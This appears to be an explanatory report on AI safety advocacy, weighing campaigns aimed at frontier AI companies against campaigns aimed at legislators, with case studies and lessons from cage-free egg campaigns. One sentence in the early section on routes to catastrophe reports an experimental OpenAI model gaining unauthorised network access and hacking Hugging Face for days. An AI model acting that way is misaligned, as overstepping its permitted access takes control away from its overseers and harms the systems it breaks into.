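# Advocacy for AI safety: pressuring companies or pressuring governments

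## What are advocates choosing between?

Advocacy for AI safety is organised effort to influence what people in power decide about advanced artificial intelligence, so that it is less likely to cause a catastrophe. The executives of a few companies decide how to build and release the strongest AI models, and they could choose to build them more carefully as soon as next month. Legislators and officials could require them to. Campaigners can press either group, but they are short of money and volunteers, so effort devoted to one mostly leaves less for the other. Organisations in the field have divided their effort very differently.

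### The companies and the danger

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known American ones are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). In an October 2024 proposal, the campaign group PauseAI (2024) described the United States as home to virtually all the leading companies. Chinese developers have since come close. Euronews (2026) cited figures from Stanford University's AI Index showing the best Chinese model only slightly behind the best American one in March 2026. Chinese developers also offer many of their models for anyone to download and run. Whether they count as frontier developers depends on how close to the highest level of capability a company must be. This matters because a promise or a law that covers only American companies looks much more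 complete if the definition excludes Chinese ones.

The list is short because training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power, and few companies can pay for it. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025) gives two reasons to think this is still true despite the cheap, capable models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: advancing the cutting edge still takes extreme amounts of computing, and many people believe that DeepSeek "distilled" its model from one of OpenAI's. Distilling means training a new model on an existing one's output, which costs less than developing a leading model. Even fewer companies supply the chips. According to PauseAI's *Theory of Change*, Nvidia designs virtually all the chips that developers use for training, TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on lithography machines from ASML. But the cost of training a model of any given capability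 keeps falling, and PauseAI expects a time when someone could train a dangerous one for a few thousand dollars.

Advocates typically name two routes to catastrophe, deliberate misuse and the loss of human control. Both appear in *Our values and priorities* by Encode, an American group that campaigns for AI laws. A New York State Senate release on the state's RAISE Act gives two examples of misuse: a model that helps someone make a bioweapon and a model that carries out crimes by itself. Loss of control means that a system acts against its makers' intentions and they cannot stop it. A small example occurred in July 2026, when an experimental OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to several computer networks and spent days hacking Hugging Face, another AI company. Fifteen states demanded an explanation, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition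 Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Encode also worries that AI will concentrate extreme power in a few hands.

The most extreme outcome of losing control of AI is human extinction. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) quotes a May 2023 statement in which a group of scientists and public figures declared that reducing this risk "should be a global priority". Some people inside the companies agree. One insider in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) put the chance above 10% within the next decade, though this is a personal judgement that nobody has a method for checking. Others in the industry reject the whole outlook. Meta's chief executive said that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

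### Target, tactic and ask

A campaign's target is the body whose decision the campaigners want to change. A campaign targeting a company succeeds when the developer changes its conduct or makes a voluntary commitment, which is a public promise that no law requires it to make or keep. A campaign targeting a state succeeds when a legislature, regulator or head of government makes a binding rule, meaning a law, regulation or order that carries a penalty for breach. Campaigns for treaties also target states, since only governments can sign them.

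The ask is the specific change that campaigners demand, and the tactic is how they press for it, such as private talks, protest, litigation or election work. It is easy to mistake a tactic for a target, especially with protests, because a company's headquarters is a good place to be filmed even when the demand is addressed to a government. In October 2026 activists rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to call for regulation from Congress, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). In November the protest group Stop the AI Race gathered there to call on Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive abilities, according to Skai.gr's *«Φρένο» στην κούρσα της AI ζητούν διαδηλωτές έξω από την OpenAI* (2026).

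Most tactics work on either companies or governments. Elections are the main exception, because the public doesn't vote for chief executives. The industry also spends money on elections. The Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, has attacked what it calls a $100 million campaign by technology companies against state AI laws, and has asked members of Congress to disavow support from the industry's political funds. Activists who agree on the danger can also split only about tactics. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that Holly Elmore, who heads PauseAI's American branch, expelled the two activists who founded Stop AI because they wanted to use illegal civil disobedience, which PauseAI rules out.

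Campaigners can make almost any demand of either companies or governments. The mildest is that developers publish a frontier safety framework, which explains how they test for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if they find them. Sixteen companies made a promise of this kind at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and The Midas Project, a watchdog, publicly tracks which ones have followed through. Encode took a similar demand to legislators, and a California State Assembly analysis lists the group among the sponsors of SB 53, which California adopted in September 2025. New York enacted its RAISE Act that December, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the two states as the first to require transparency from frontier developers.

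Admitting outside evaluators is a stronger demand, because it no longer leaves the developer to evaluate itself. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had founded an institute called AVERI to promote external audits of frontier models and develop standards for them. Developers can agree to audits voluntarily, as The Midas Project recommends. In Illinois, SB 315, a law that Encode helped to pass, requires third-party audits of frontier companies' safety practices.

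The demand to slow AI development has led to an open dispute over whether companies or governments should be the target. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). (Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without necessarily stopping it.) Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied that the companies should act themselves. "They could just stop," he wrote, in a remark quoted by The Next Web. This criticism is fair to the chief executives who signed, but less so to the engineers, who can stop only their own work. The petitioners answered that no company or country will slow down alone.

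From the beginning, advocates have demanded a halt from both companies and governments. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Fortune (2023) reported that the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree. They did not explain how anyone would verify the halt.

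Advocates usually ask companies and governments for different things. A chief executive can promise only for one company, so Stop the AI Race asks executives for a conditional pause, a promise to stop developing stronger models if every other major developer credibly does the same. A legislature can ban development for everyone in its territory, so it needs no such condition. The British group ControlAI has drafted a bill to prevent the development of superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in the UK parliament. But it is a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law.

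Some campaigns fit both categories because they press a government to obtain terms from a single company. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to let it turn its business, which a non-profit controlled, into a public benefit corporation. Campaigners pressed the attorneys general, who obtained 20 concessions in return for letting OpenAI proceed, according to the coalition Not For Private Gain (2026). One requires directors to consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security. This report counts such cases as pressure on governments, because the company gave way to a public authority.

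### Who presses whom

The Midas Project works mainly on companies. It describes itself as a watchdog that monitors technology firms and publicises corner-cutting. When it finds a developer retreating from a stated policy, it documents the gap and tries to mobilise employees, customers and civil-society allies until the company corrects itself. This is the clearest case of a corporate campaign, meaning organised outside pressure on a named company to change a practice. The group has also begun to use the law. According to Fortune (2026), it alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex.

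Stop the AI Race also began with companies. In September 2025 it asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to commit to a conditional pause, and in March 2026 Stop The AI Race (2026) extended the demand to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, with independent auditors to check that everyone complied. Sloan, who joined one of the group's marches, admired this demand because someone could conceivably meet it. With the November appeal to Trump and Xi, the group began to target governments as well as companies. The appeal also extended beyond San Francisco. The organisers' notice in L'Agenda Militant Indépendant, *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA*, announces a march from the American embassy to the Chinese one on the same day.

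ControlAI and Encode both press governments, but for different policies. ControlAI wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and its main tactic is briefing lawmakers privately. It reports having briefed more than 300 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, and more than 100 British lawmakers support its campaign. In Washington, it says it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. Encode, which calls itself "pro-human pro-AI", works for narrower laws that can pass now, on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and audits. It also fought in Congress against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and it joined the campaign over OpenAI's restructuring, the closest it comes to pressuring a company.

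PauseAI pressures both companies and governments. Joep Meindertsma founded it in the Netherlands in May 2023, and its central aim is a global pause by treaty. In London in February 2026, its British branch asked the chief executives of the leading companies to support a pause publicly. PauseAI (2026) presented this as "the first step towards binding international regulation" and also criticised the British government for passing no new law. By November the organisers of another London march were calling for stricter regulation, according to Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*. The American branch, a separate organisation, holds meetings with members of Congress. Unlike the other groups' sites, PauseAI's also proposes lobbying the few firms that make the equipment for AI chips, and the governments with leverage over them, so that a halt by one supplier would halt the whole industry.

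### Five yardsticks

An advocacy group can win what it asked for without making anyone safer. The value of a win depends on the same five factors whether it is a company's promise or a state's law.

One factor is the chance that pressure changes the decision. A change counts only if it would not have happened without the pressure, which makes credit hard to assign. SB 53 had two sponsors besides Encode and a broad coalition behind it, so its passage alone doesn't show how much Encode's work contributed.

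Another is coverage, the share of frontier development that the measure reaches. A promise by Anthropic covers only Anthropic. Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer at the November protest, told reporters that if Anthropic alone slows down, OpenAI takes the lead, and if the United States alone slows down, China does (reported by Skai.gr). State action covers more than a single company's promise, but a national law still leaves out development in other countries.

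Compliance is the degree to which developers do what a promise or rule requires. Even a law doesn't guarantee compliance, because someone has to notice a breach and be willing to punish it, and the meaning of a new rule may be unclear. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, The Midas Project argued that if OpenAI found the rules unclear, it should have cleared them up before the release. Fortune reported that the penalties under SB 53 could run into millions of dollars if an investigation confirmed the allegations.

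Company commitments and state laws also differ in how long they are likely to last. A company can withdraw a voluntary commitment whenever it likes. A state law is harder for the state itself to undo, but in the United States it could be removed by federal pre-emption, in which a national law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. Carnegie Endowment (2026) called pre-emption the biggest question about the new state laws. Two attempts to bar state AI regulation failed in Congress in 2025, and the White House promised that December to try again. When a rule is in force matters as much as how long it lasts, because a rule that lapses before dangerous models arrive can't protect anyone from them.

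The last criterion is how much risk a measure would remove if everyone obeyed it. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, rates SB 53 poorly on this. He says a developer must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", describe it honestly and not violate it, and may change it as needed. A developer could therefore comply fully with a poor plan. ControlAI's prohibition would remove far more risk if every country adopted and obeyed it, but it is far less likely to become law.

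## How does outside pressure change what a company does?

No law obliges a company to do what campaigners ask, so campaigners have to make refusing worse for the company than agreeing. Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, call this private politics, which means trying to change a company's conduct through its customers, staff and reputation rather than through a legislature, an agency or a court. Activists often turn to it after failing to get what they want from government. When the Sierra Club, an environmental group, failed to get the US Senate to raise fuel economy standards, its director announced that "we're going now to the customers".

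### When does a company give in?

In Baron and Diermeier's model, a campaign is a take-it-or-leave-it offer. It contains a demand, a reward *r* if the company accepts and a harm *h* if it refuses. The reward might be public praise, a seal of approval or a promise to leave the company alone. The harm might be a boycott, bad publicity or trouble with recruitment. If π(old) is the company's profit under its current practice and π(new) its profit after meeting the demand, it accepts when

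π(new) + r ≥ π(old) − h

Write C for the cost of conceding, π(old) − π(new), and the condition becomes C ≤ h + r. Campaigners may also fail to raise the money to follow through. If the chance that they can is *s*, the company gives in when

C ≤ s × (h + r)

A company yields when meeting the campaign's demand would cost less than the damage it expects to avoid and the reward it expects to gain combined. Baron and Diermeier compare such campaigns to extortion, because a campaign leaves the company worse off than if the campaigners had never appeared.

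This example of a cheap request uses invented figures. Campaigners want a developer to publish a safety report with each new model. Writing the reports, having lawyers check them and letting rivals read them would cost the company $3 million. A campaign against the company would cost it $20 million, and praise for publishing would be worth $1 million. The company thinks there is a 40% chance that the campaigners will follow through, whether with the campaign or the praise. The expected benefit of publishing is therefore 0.4 × $21 million, or $8.4 million. This exceeds the $3 million cost, so the company publishes.

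Now suppose, again with invented figures, that the campaigners want a flagship model delayed by three months. Each month costs the company $500 million in profit, partly because customers go to rivals, so C is $1.5 billion. Even if this campaign is ten times as powerful as the last one, the right-hand side comes to only $84 million, which would justify a delay of about five days, so the company refuses. At the same odds, harm and reward together would have to reach $3.75 billion for the company to agree.

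When a change is expensive for a company, campaigners can ask for less of it. In Baron and Diermeier's model, with simple cost functions, the best demand is inversely proportional to the square of the company's cost per unit of change. Doubling that cost cuts the best demand to a quarter, because each dollar of threatened harm secures half as much change and campaigners find it worth threatening only half as much harm. Pressure on a company therefore suits inexpensive demands, such as publishing a report. To get a long delay, campaigners need either a far larger threat or a government, which can impose the delay without the company's agreement.

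How much a company loses by conceding also depends on its competitors. The first company to concede can expect to lose ground to its rivals, unless it thinks campaigners will target them next. Once it has conceded, it has a reason to want the others bound too. After the Rainforest Action Network (RAN), an American environmental group, won concessions from Citigroup over the projects it financed, Citigroup's chief executive offered to telephone the next two banks on RAN's list and urge them to follow. Whether an AI developer could count on its rivals to follow depends on the race between developers, which this report covers later.

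The model accounts for conviction only in companies that refuse on principle. But an executive who already agrees with the campaigners may count the change as a benefit, which lowers C. The model also barely covers speed. RAN budgets for campaigns that last three to five years and cost $1 million a year, and Citigroup held out for three years. A frontier developer can release several models in that time.

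### Customers, staff, investors and regulators

The harm in the inequality comes through several channels, and their strength depends on whom the company needs. Baron and Diermeier take their cases from timber, banking, food and similar industries, so applying them to a frontier developer that sells mainly to businesses takes some guesswork.

Customers are probably a weak source of pressure on an AI company. Boycotts work best where the public buys the product directly and can easily switch. Baron and Diermeier cite a study of the animal rights group PETA, whose campaigns against animal testing succeeded with cosmetics firms but failed with pharmaceutical companies. Rainforest Action Network (RAN) avoids the word "boycott" because it finds lost sales too hard to demonstrate. A business choosing an AI model presumably cares about price, capability and whether the model will embarrass it, and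 much less about a catastrophe that would affect everyone.

Campaigners can press a company's customers instead of the company itself. *Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism* (2016) describes how activists began disrupting the supply and distribution chains of firms they found too difficult to target directly. Rainforest Action Network (RAN) wanted the timber company Boise Cascade to stop logging old-growth forest, but few members of the public had heard of Boise Cascade. So RAN went to the copy-shop chain Kinko's and then to Home Depot, the largest home-improvement retailer. It also prepared advertisements aimed at customers of Home Depot's rival Lowe's, which agreed to RAN's demands before any of them ran. Boise Cascade gave in because it faced losing part of its market. The equivalent in AI would be to press well-known companies that buy from a developer, but this requires an acceptable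 alternative supplier. A retailer could buy other timber, whereas a business that drops one frontier model may move to another developer with the same practices.

Outside pressure seems to work most strongly through a company's staff and recruits. Baron and Diermeier list mobilising students against a company's recruiters among the harms activists can inflict. When RAN targeted the timber company Weyerhaeuser, managers used the staff newsletter to defend its forestry and keep up morale. A frontier developer has more reason to worry, since few people can do its research and its rivals would gladly hire them. Many of these people already share the campaigners' concerns, as the 1,200 signatures on the July 2026 petition suggest. But they may support publishing safety tests and still oppose a delay to the model they are building. A researcher who resigns in protest may also take their skills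 to a competitor.

Investors respond to scandal, but usually modestly. Michael Rock's 2003 study of anti-sweatshop campaigns found that publicity reduced the market value of the clothing and shoe companies involved by an average of 0.82%, or about $70 million each. Studies of other kinds of misconduct have found falls of up to about 6%, and some have found no effect. These figures probably overstate the effect of a typical campaign, because researchers tend to study scandals that made the news. Campaigners can also buy shares and file resolutions, but only at publicly traded companies. Investors are likely to oppose demands for delay, since they have paid for the company to stay ahead.

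A company's reputation with regulators matters however it makes its sales. Baron and Diermeier count regulatory risk as a form of harm because a campaign attracts politicians, and the prospect of new rules makes it more expensive to raise capital. This pressure should be strongest when a company needs an official's permission, as OpenAI did for its restructuring. It is weak where the government does not want to regulate. Campaigners who use it rely partly on the state's power, so winning laws, or making them look likely, also gives campaigners more influence over companies.

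### The campaigns for cage-free eggs

The argument for corporate campaigns in AI safety draws mainly on the campaigns against battery cages, in which a laying hen has less than half a square foot of space. According to *Why Are the US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?*, a history from Open Philanthropy, the campaigns' main funder, advocates first pursued laws. They won a ballot measure against the cages in California in 2008, and two years later the state's legislature extended the ban to eggs sold there. In 2011 the Humane Society of the United States made a truce with the egg producers' trade association. The ballot campaigns stopped, and the two sides agreed to seek a national law requiring larger cages. Congress refused to pass it after lobbying by pork and beef producers who feared the precedent. The main groups did not concentrate on getting companies to stop buying eggs from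 caged hens until the deal collapsed in 2014.

Campaigners for cage-free eggs took on the food industry one sector at a time, so that each company would feel pressure from its peers. Food-service companies such as Aramark and Sodexo pledged to go cage-free in early 2015. McDonald's, which Open Philanthropy calls a critical domino, followed that September, and Taco Bell and Wendy's pledged in the months after. Food manufacturers pledged next, as did the big grocers in 2016, including Kroger and Walmart. By the time Open Philanthropy wrote its account, more than 200 American companies had pledged, including all of the top 25 grocers. Open Philanthropy gave about $3 million to four groups for the American campaigns.

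The groups began politely where they could. Over a decade they had built relationships with executives, held training days for food buyers and bought advertisements in the trade press praising companies that changed. If a company refused, they tried to meet it and explain the campaign they were about to launch, which was often enough to change its mind. If it wasn't, they organised petitions, protests outside shops, undercover videos, shareholder resolutions and advertisements around the company's headquarters, and Brad Pitt and Ryan Gosling wrote letters. Most of the major groups had also agreed, for the first time, to press a single issue, so companies no longer faced several demands at once.

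The structure of the industry helped because a few retailers and restaurant chains had gained so much buying power that one pledge could affect a great many farms, according to *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025) by Coefficient Giving, the same funder under a new name. By August 2025, more than 3,400 companies worldwide had promised to use only cage-free eggs, and the share of American hens living without cages had risen from 10% to 46%. BriefGlance's *Cage-Free Divide* (2026) put the share at 48% in May 2026.

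#### Did companies keep the pledges?

For a long time, companies kept most of their pledges to switch to cage-free eggs. Sarfas's *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, a report from the campaigners, found that companies had fulfilled 92% of the pledges due by the end of 2024. But more than 1,000 pledges, about 40% of the total, fell due in 2025. *Tactics In Practice*, a review by Faunalytics, a research group for animal advocates, reports that by February 2026 companies had fulfilled only 64% of all pledges due by the end of 2025. Since that figure includes the earlier pledges, the rate for those due in 2025 must be lower still. The 64% figure also counts companies rather than hens, so a café chain counts as much as a supermarket.

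Some large companies have broken their pledges. Kroger missed its 2025 deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*. Ohlemeier (2026), in *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust*, also names the food manufacturers Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods. Other companies have complied where it is easiest. According to a campaigners' press release carried in LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), Unilever uses only cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but reported that 7% of its eggs in Asia and Oceania were cage-free in 2023, and will drop its worldwide goal. Sodexo, one of the first to pledge, has given itself until as late as 2035 in some countries. In *Tell Corporate Execs*, the Humane League accuses six global brands of abandoning their pledges.

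Renewed pressure can get a company to recommit to a change it has delayed. The supermarket group Ahold Delhaize postponed its 2025 target and then, after a campaign, committed to 2032. This was a partial win, since the new date is seven years later and campaigners had to push again for something they had already been promised.

Companies have kept a much smaller share of their promises under the Better Chicken Commitment, which is more demanding than the cage-free egg pledge. It requires more space, better housing, humane slaughter and slower-growing breeds for chickens raised for meat, with outside checks. Faunalytics reports that companies had fulfilled just 6% of these pledges due by 2025. Cost may not explain the gap, because the estimates overlap. Producing chicken to this standard costs 6% to 22% more, and cage-free egg housing costs at least 8% to 19% more. The chicken campaign is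 also younger, and its pledge involves several changes, while the egg pledge involves one. The lesson for AI campaigners may be that simplicity matters as much as cost, because a single change that outsiders can see is easier to enforce than a package of changes.

#### How much did the campaigns cause?

Open Philanthropy says it is confident that the pledges would not have happened without the advocates, but it doesn't give its evidence. It also concedes that much or all of the success may have been inevitable after the earliest pledges, which came before its grants. According to a summary by Faunalytics, Founders Pledge, which advises donors, found that companies often pledged straight after a campaign targeted them, some in joint press releases with the campaigners, and that few pledged while the campaigns were on hold. This is decent evidence that campaigns produce pledges, but it isn't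 conclusive, because California's sales law took effect in January 2015, just as the campaigns were starting again.

*The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Animal Welfare Standards* (Mendez and Peacock, 2023) examines whether companies' cage-free pledges change farms. It compares the number of pledges in each of 44 countries with the share of hens living without cages from 2006 to 2018, controlling for laws and bird flu. Each additional pledge was associated with a rise of 0.035 percentage points in that share (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.06). At that rate, Canada's 16 new pledges in 2017 would have moved 0.56% of the country's hens, or nearly 147,000 birds, out of cages. Mendez and Peacock place moderate confidence in the result and disclose a relationship between their affiliations and the Humane League. Their data end before most of the pledges' deadlines.

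The same study is much less informative about laws. An extra year under cage-free legislation was associated with a rise of only 0.04 percentage points in the cage-free share, which was not statistically significant. Yet countries that had such a law throughout the period had a share about 61 points higher than countries that never had one. Too few countries changed their laws during those years to show how much of this gap the laws caused.

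Other evidence suggests that laws play a large part. California, Massachusetts, Oregon and Washington are among the states that have banned the sale of caged eggs, and Truthout's *Corporate Cage-Free Commitments Are Only Meaningful With Accountability* points out that such bans apply wherever the hens live. The bans also cover companies that never made a pledge. Faunalytics' *Cage-Free Hotel Pledges Mean Little Without Strong Regulation* summarises a study of hotel chains by researchers at Michigan State University, who concluded that regulation was the main driver of cage-free buying. Guests don't choose a hotel based on its eggs. In markets with strong rules, the hotels that chains manage themselves can reach 80% to 90% cage-free, while in much of Asia, Latin America and Africa the share is often below half. A hospitality industry body commissioned the study, and hotels have an interest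 in blaming governments for their own broken promises. Still, the price gap it reports matters, with cage-free eggs costing about 10% more in Europe and 80% to 300% more in developing markets. Companies have kept their pledges best where the extra cost was small or a law made everyone pay it.

Supporters also point to the campaigns' low cost. Saulius Šimčikas estimated that each dollar spent on winning corporate pledges improved 9 to 120 years of chicken life, counting both laying hens and chickens raised for meat. Marinella Capriati estimated 10 years of hen life per dollar. Mendez and Peacock object that neither had a rigorous way to separate the campaigns' effect from other causes, and that both left out the effects of laws. The estimates also predate the missed deadlines of 2025. The improvement in each year of life may also be small. Animal Charity Evaluators' *What is the effect of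 cage-free corporate outreach on egg-laying hens' welfare?* accepts at least nine hen-years per dollar as likely but adds that no housing system is ideal for hens. None of these numbers can sensibly be converted into reductions in AI risk.

### Can AI campaigners copy this?

In 2023 Jamie Harris, who had studied the history of several social movements, argued that outside pressure could change what companies do. Animal advocates had won about 3,000 corporate policies in a decade, and by then companies had kept 88% of the cage-free pledges that had fallen due. Harris had also found that similar tactics worked elsewhere. Opponents of the death penalty had disrupted the supply of drugs for lethal injections, and pressure had probably hastened Starbucks' adoption of Fair Trade coffee. These are selected successes, and Harris acknowledged that each came with caveats.

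Harris thought AI safety had expert researchers at one end and small protest groups such as PauseAI at the other, with almost nobody between them. The missing organisation would have permanent paid staff and target particular companies, starting with friendly meetings but willing to embarrass a company that refused. Harris suggested testing messages and demands, learning by running small campaigns, and paying animal groups, which were short of money, to lend experienced campaigners because AI safety was short of campaigning expertise.

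Tyler Johnston, who had recently left corporate campaigning at the Humane League to explore the same idea and later founded The Midas Project, agreed about the gap. But experience had led Johnston to roughly the inequality above, which is discouraging when applied to AI. A food company that goes cage-free pays slightly more for one ingredient and can calculate the increase in advance. An AI company that falls behind may lose a share of the most valuable market in the world. Johnston pointed to Google, which held over 90% of web search and still went into "code red" when Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing. If the cost of meaningful safeguards has no clear upper limit, a campaign would have to threaten an enormous loss.

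Harris replied that the race also makes companies easier to hurt. If a delay of a few months does so much damage, then anything that might cause one is a powerful threat. Harris added that a company with many products, such as Microsoft, might be more exposed to a boycott over its chatbot than a specialist like OpenAI. Johnston accepted the main point and became much less certain of the objection.

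Johnston may have conceded too much. If the threatened harm is lost time, a month is worth the same to the company whether it is lost to the campaign or to the delay campaigners demand, so the value of a month drops out of the inequality. The company gives in only if the campaign can credibly threaten to delay it by more months than the demand would. Harris's reply works well for a safety report, which takes almost no time, but does little for a three-month delay, because a campaign able to hold up a frontier developer for three months would hardly need the developer's consent.

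Johnston also worried that campaigners didn't yet know exactly what to ask for. Companies like vague promises and resist precise ones, and a demand for outside audits means little until someone has decided who audits what. Animal groups had the same problem when they wanted slower-growing chickens but didn't know which breeds were best. They got companies to promise to use whichever breeds a trusted certifier approved once research was complete. Johnston wanted a similar body for AI that would approve safety tests designed by others, so that no company had to commit to a single tester whose standards might slip. Harris thought campaigners should watch for the lack of detail but not hold back because of it. The audit institute AVERI, which had been founded by 2026, may eventually fill part of this gap.

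Others in the discussion disagreed about how hard to push. An animal welfare researcher thought more radical tactics would be unhelpful while AI companies and governments were saying they intended to regulate. Harris answered that good intentions often fail unless someone enforces them, and suggested starting with companies that lag on safety, which might reduce the pressure on safer companies to cut corners. Another participant thought AI should be an easier case than animal welfare, because executives would be protecting their own lives and families, but doubted that companies would stop without regulation and treaties.

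### Pressure that rewards the wrong thing

A pressure campaign can achieve its aims and still make matters worse. In *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, Johnston warns that reputational pressure may teach a company to look better instead of being better. Johnston's example is an advertising campaign against responsible scaling policies, an early form of frontier safety framework, that quoted AI executives who had admitted their technology could end in catastrophe. Johnston considers such admissions valuable because they encourage legislators and the public to take the danger seriously. If campaigners use each admission to attack companies, executives will learn to say less, and a company that publishes an inadequate safety policy may be attacked more than one that publishes none.

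In Baron and Diermeier's model, campaigners get most from a company that is likely to give in, so a "soft" company faces larger demands and heavier threats than a "hard" one. Rainforest Action Network chose Ford over General Motors for its climate campaign, even though General Motors had opposed climate measures more strongly. Ford's chairman was sympathetic, and its single prominent brand was easier to attack. A soft company therefore has an incentive to appear hard, for instance by fighting regulators and lawsuits when it might otherwise have settled.

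Johnston proposed praising progress even when it falls short, as Mercy for Animals did when it commended the restaurant chain Popeyes for a chicken welfare pledge. One respondent defended the advertisements, arguing that if executives believe they may be endangering everyone, the public has a right to know and is right to be astonished that they carry on. The campaigners thought the companies had already broken trust by building the systems at all. Johnston agreed that the public should know, but objected to using the quotations to punish a company for its safety policy.

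Another commenter recommended that some groups give more praise while others attack more, and saw almost no risk of executives going quiet. The commenter appealed to the radical flank effect, in which an extreme group makes a moderate one more acceptable. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* supports this, describing how pressure from RAN made Greenpeace a more appealing partner for the office-supplies chain Staples. Johnston answered that the effect concerns extreme action on an issue in general, and gives no reason to think that attacking a modest reform makes that reform more likely. In Johnston's experience, activists who called cage-free eggs a scam had only spread the belief that the change was meaningless. The commenter was persuaded and retracted the comment.

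But praise may not be worth much to a company. RAN doubts that its own praise helps the companies it has targeted, and Baron and Diermeier say campaigns are mostly negative partly because useful rewards are costly to deliver. A credible promise to leave a company alone could be worth more. In Baron and Diermeier's model, a company gains nothing by improving early if the campaigners will come back with a larger demand, and even if one group keeps its word, another may attack. The egg campaigners reduced this danger by agreeing on a single demand. AI groups variously want published frameworks, audits, a conditional pause and a ban on superintelligence, so a developer that satisfies one group can still expect protests from another.

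## What has pressure on AI companies won so far?

Pressure on frontier developers has won some changes of wording, some sympathetic remarks from executives and perhaps one substantial concession, a promise by Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. It is doubtful how much credit campaigners deserve for that promise, since their largest marches drew a few hundred people and the companies had several other reasons to make it.

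### Google's late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without publishing any safety results. A brief summary followed about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. PauseAI regarded the delay as a breach of the promise that Google and fifteen other companies had made in Seoul. On 30 June about 60 protesters staged a mock trial of the company outside Google DeepMind's London office. In August PauseAI's British branch published an open letter signed by 60 British MPs and peers. The signatories asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety results on a fixed timetable and to name the outside bodies that test each model.

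These requests should have been among the easiest for a company to grant. Google replied that it was already keeping its commitments. The two reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro came out before the protest, so they weren't a result of it. The campaign's clearest achievement was to involve 60 legislators in a dispute about Google's reporting, which may affect later laws more than it affected Google.

### The QuitGPT boycott

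QuitGPT, a boycott that began in early 2026, urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Its organisers objected to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife to a fund supporting Donald Trump, and to the US immigration agency's use of a recruitment tool built on an OpenAI model. The boycott was not mainly about catastrophic risk.

The boycott grew suddenly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon. Anthropic had just lost its standing with the Pentagon by refusing to let its AI be used for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. QuitGPT soon claimed more than 1.5 million participants, though this included people who had only made a pledge or shared something online. Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, found that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in a day.

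Within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the company added contract terms against domestic surveillance of Americans. No other campaign described here got such a quick response. But OpenAI's own staff were also objecting, and the company kept the contract.

Conditions suited a boycott because the public buys ChatGPT directly and a rival had just publicly refused the same work. A campaign for slower development would have no comparable rival to recommend.

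### Stop the AI Race

Stop the AI Race began with a hunger strike. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi and one other protester fasted outside Google DeepMind's London office, asking Demis Hassabis to promise a conditional pause. He did not, but according to Stop the AI Race, he said at the World Economic Forum in Davos the following January that he would be open to such a pause, which had been the strikers' main demand. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there that he and Hassabis would "figure something out" if they were the only ones in the race. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* describes several AI leaders at Davos saying that slowing down would probably be better for everyone, which makes a two-person hunger strike a weak explanation for their statements.

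Marchers in London made a similar demand of chief executives in February 2026, at a protest that PauseAI's British branch helped to organise. PauseAI counted more than 300 people and called it the largest protest ever to focus on AI safety.

On 21 March about 200 people marched in San Francisco to the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to demand that their chief executives commit to pausing if everyone else does. The month before, Anthropic had dropped its own commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous. The organisers also cited OpenAI's promise in its charter to stop competing with a project that is closer to artificial general intelligence, though this differs from a promise to stop when everyone stops.

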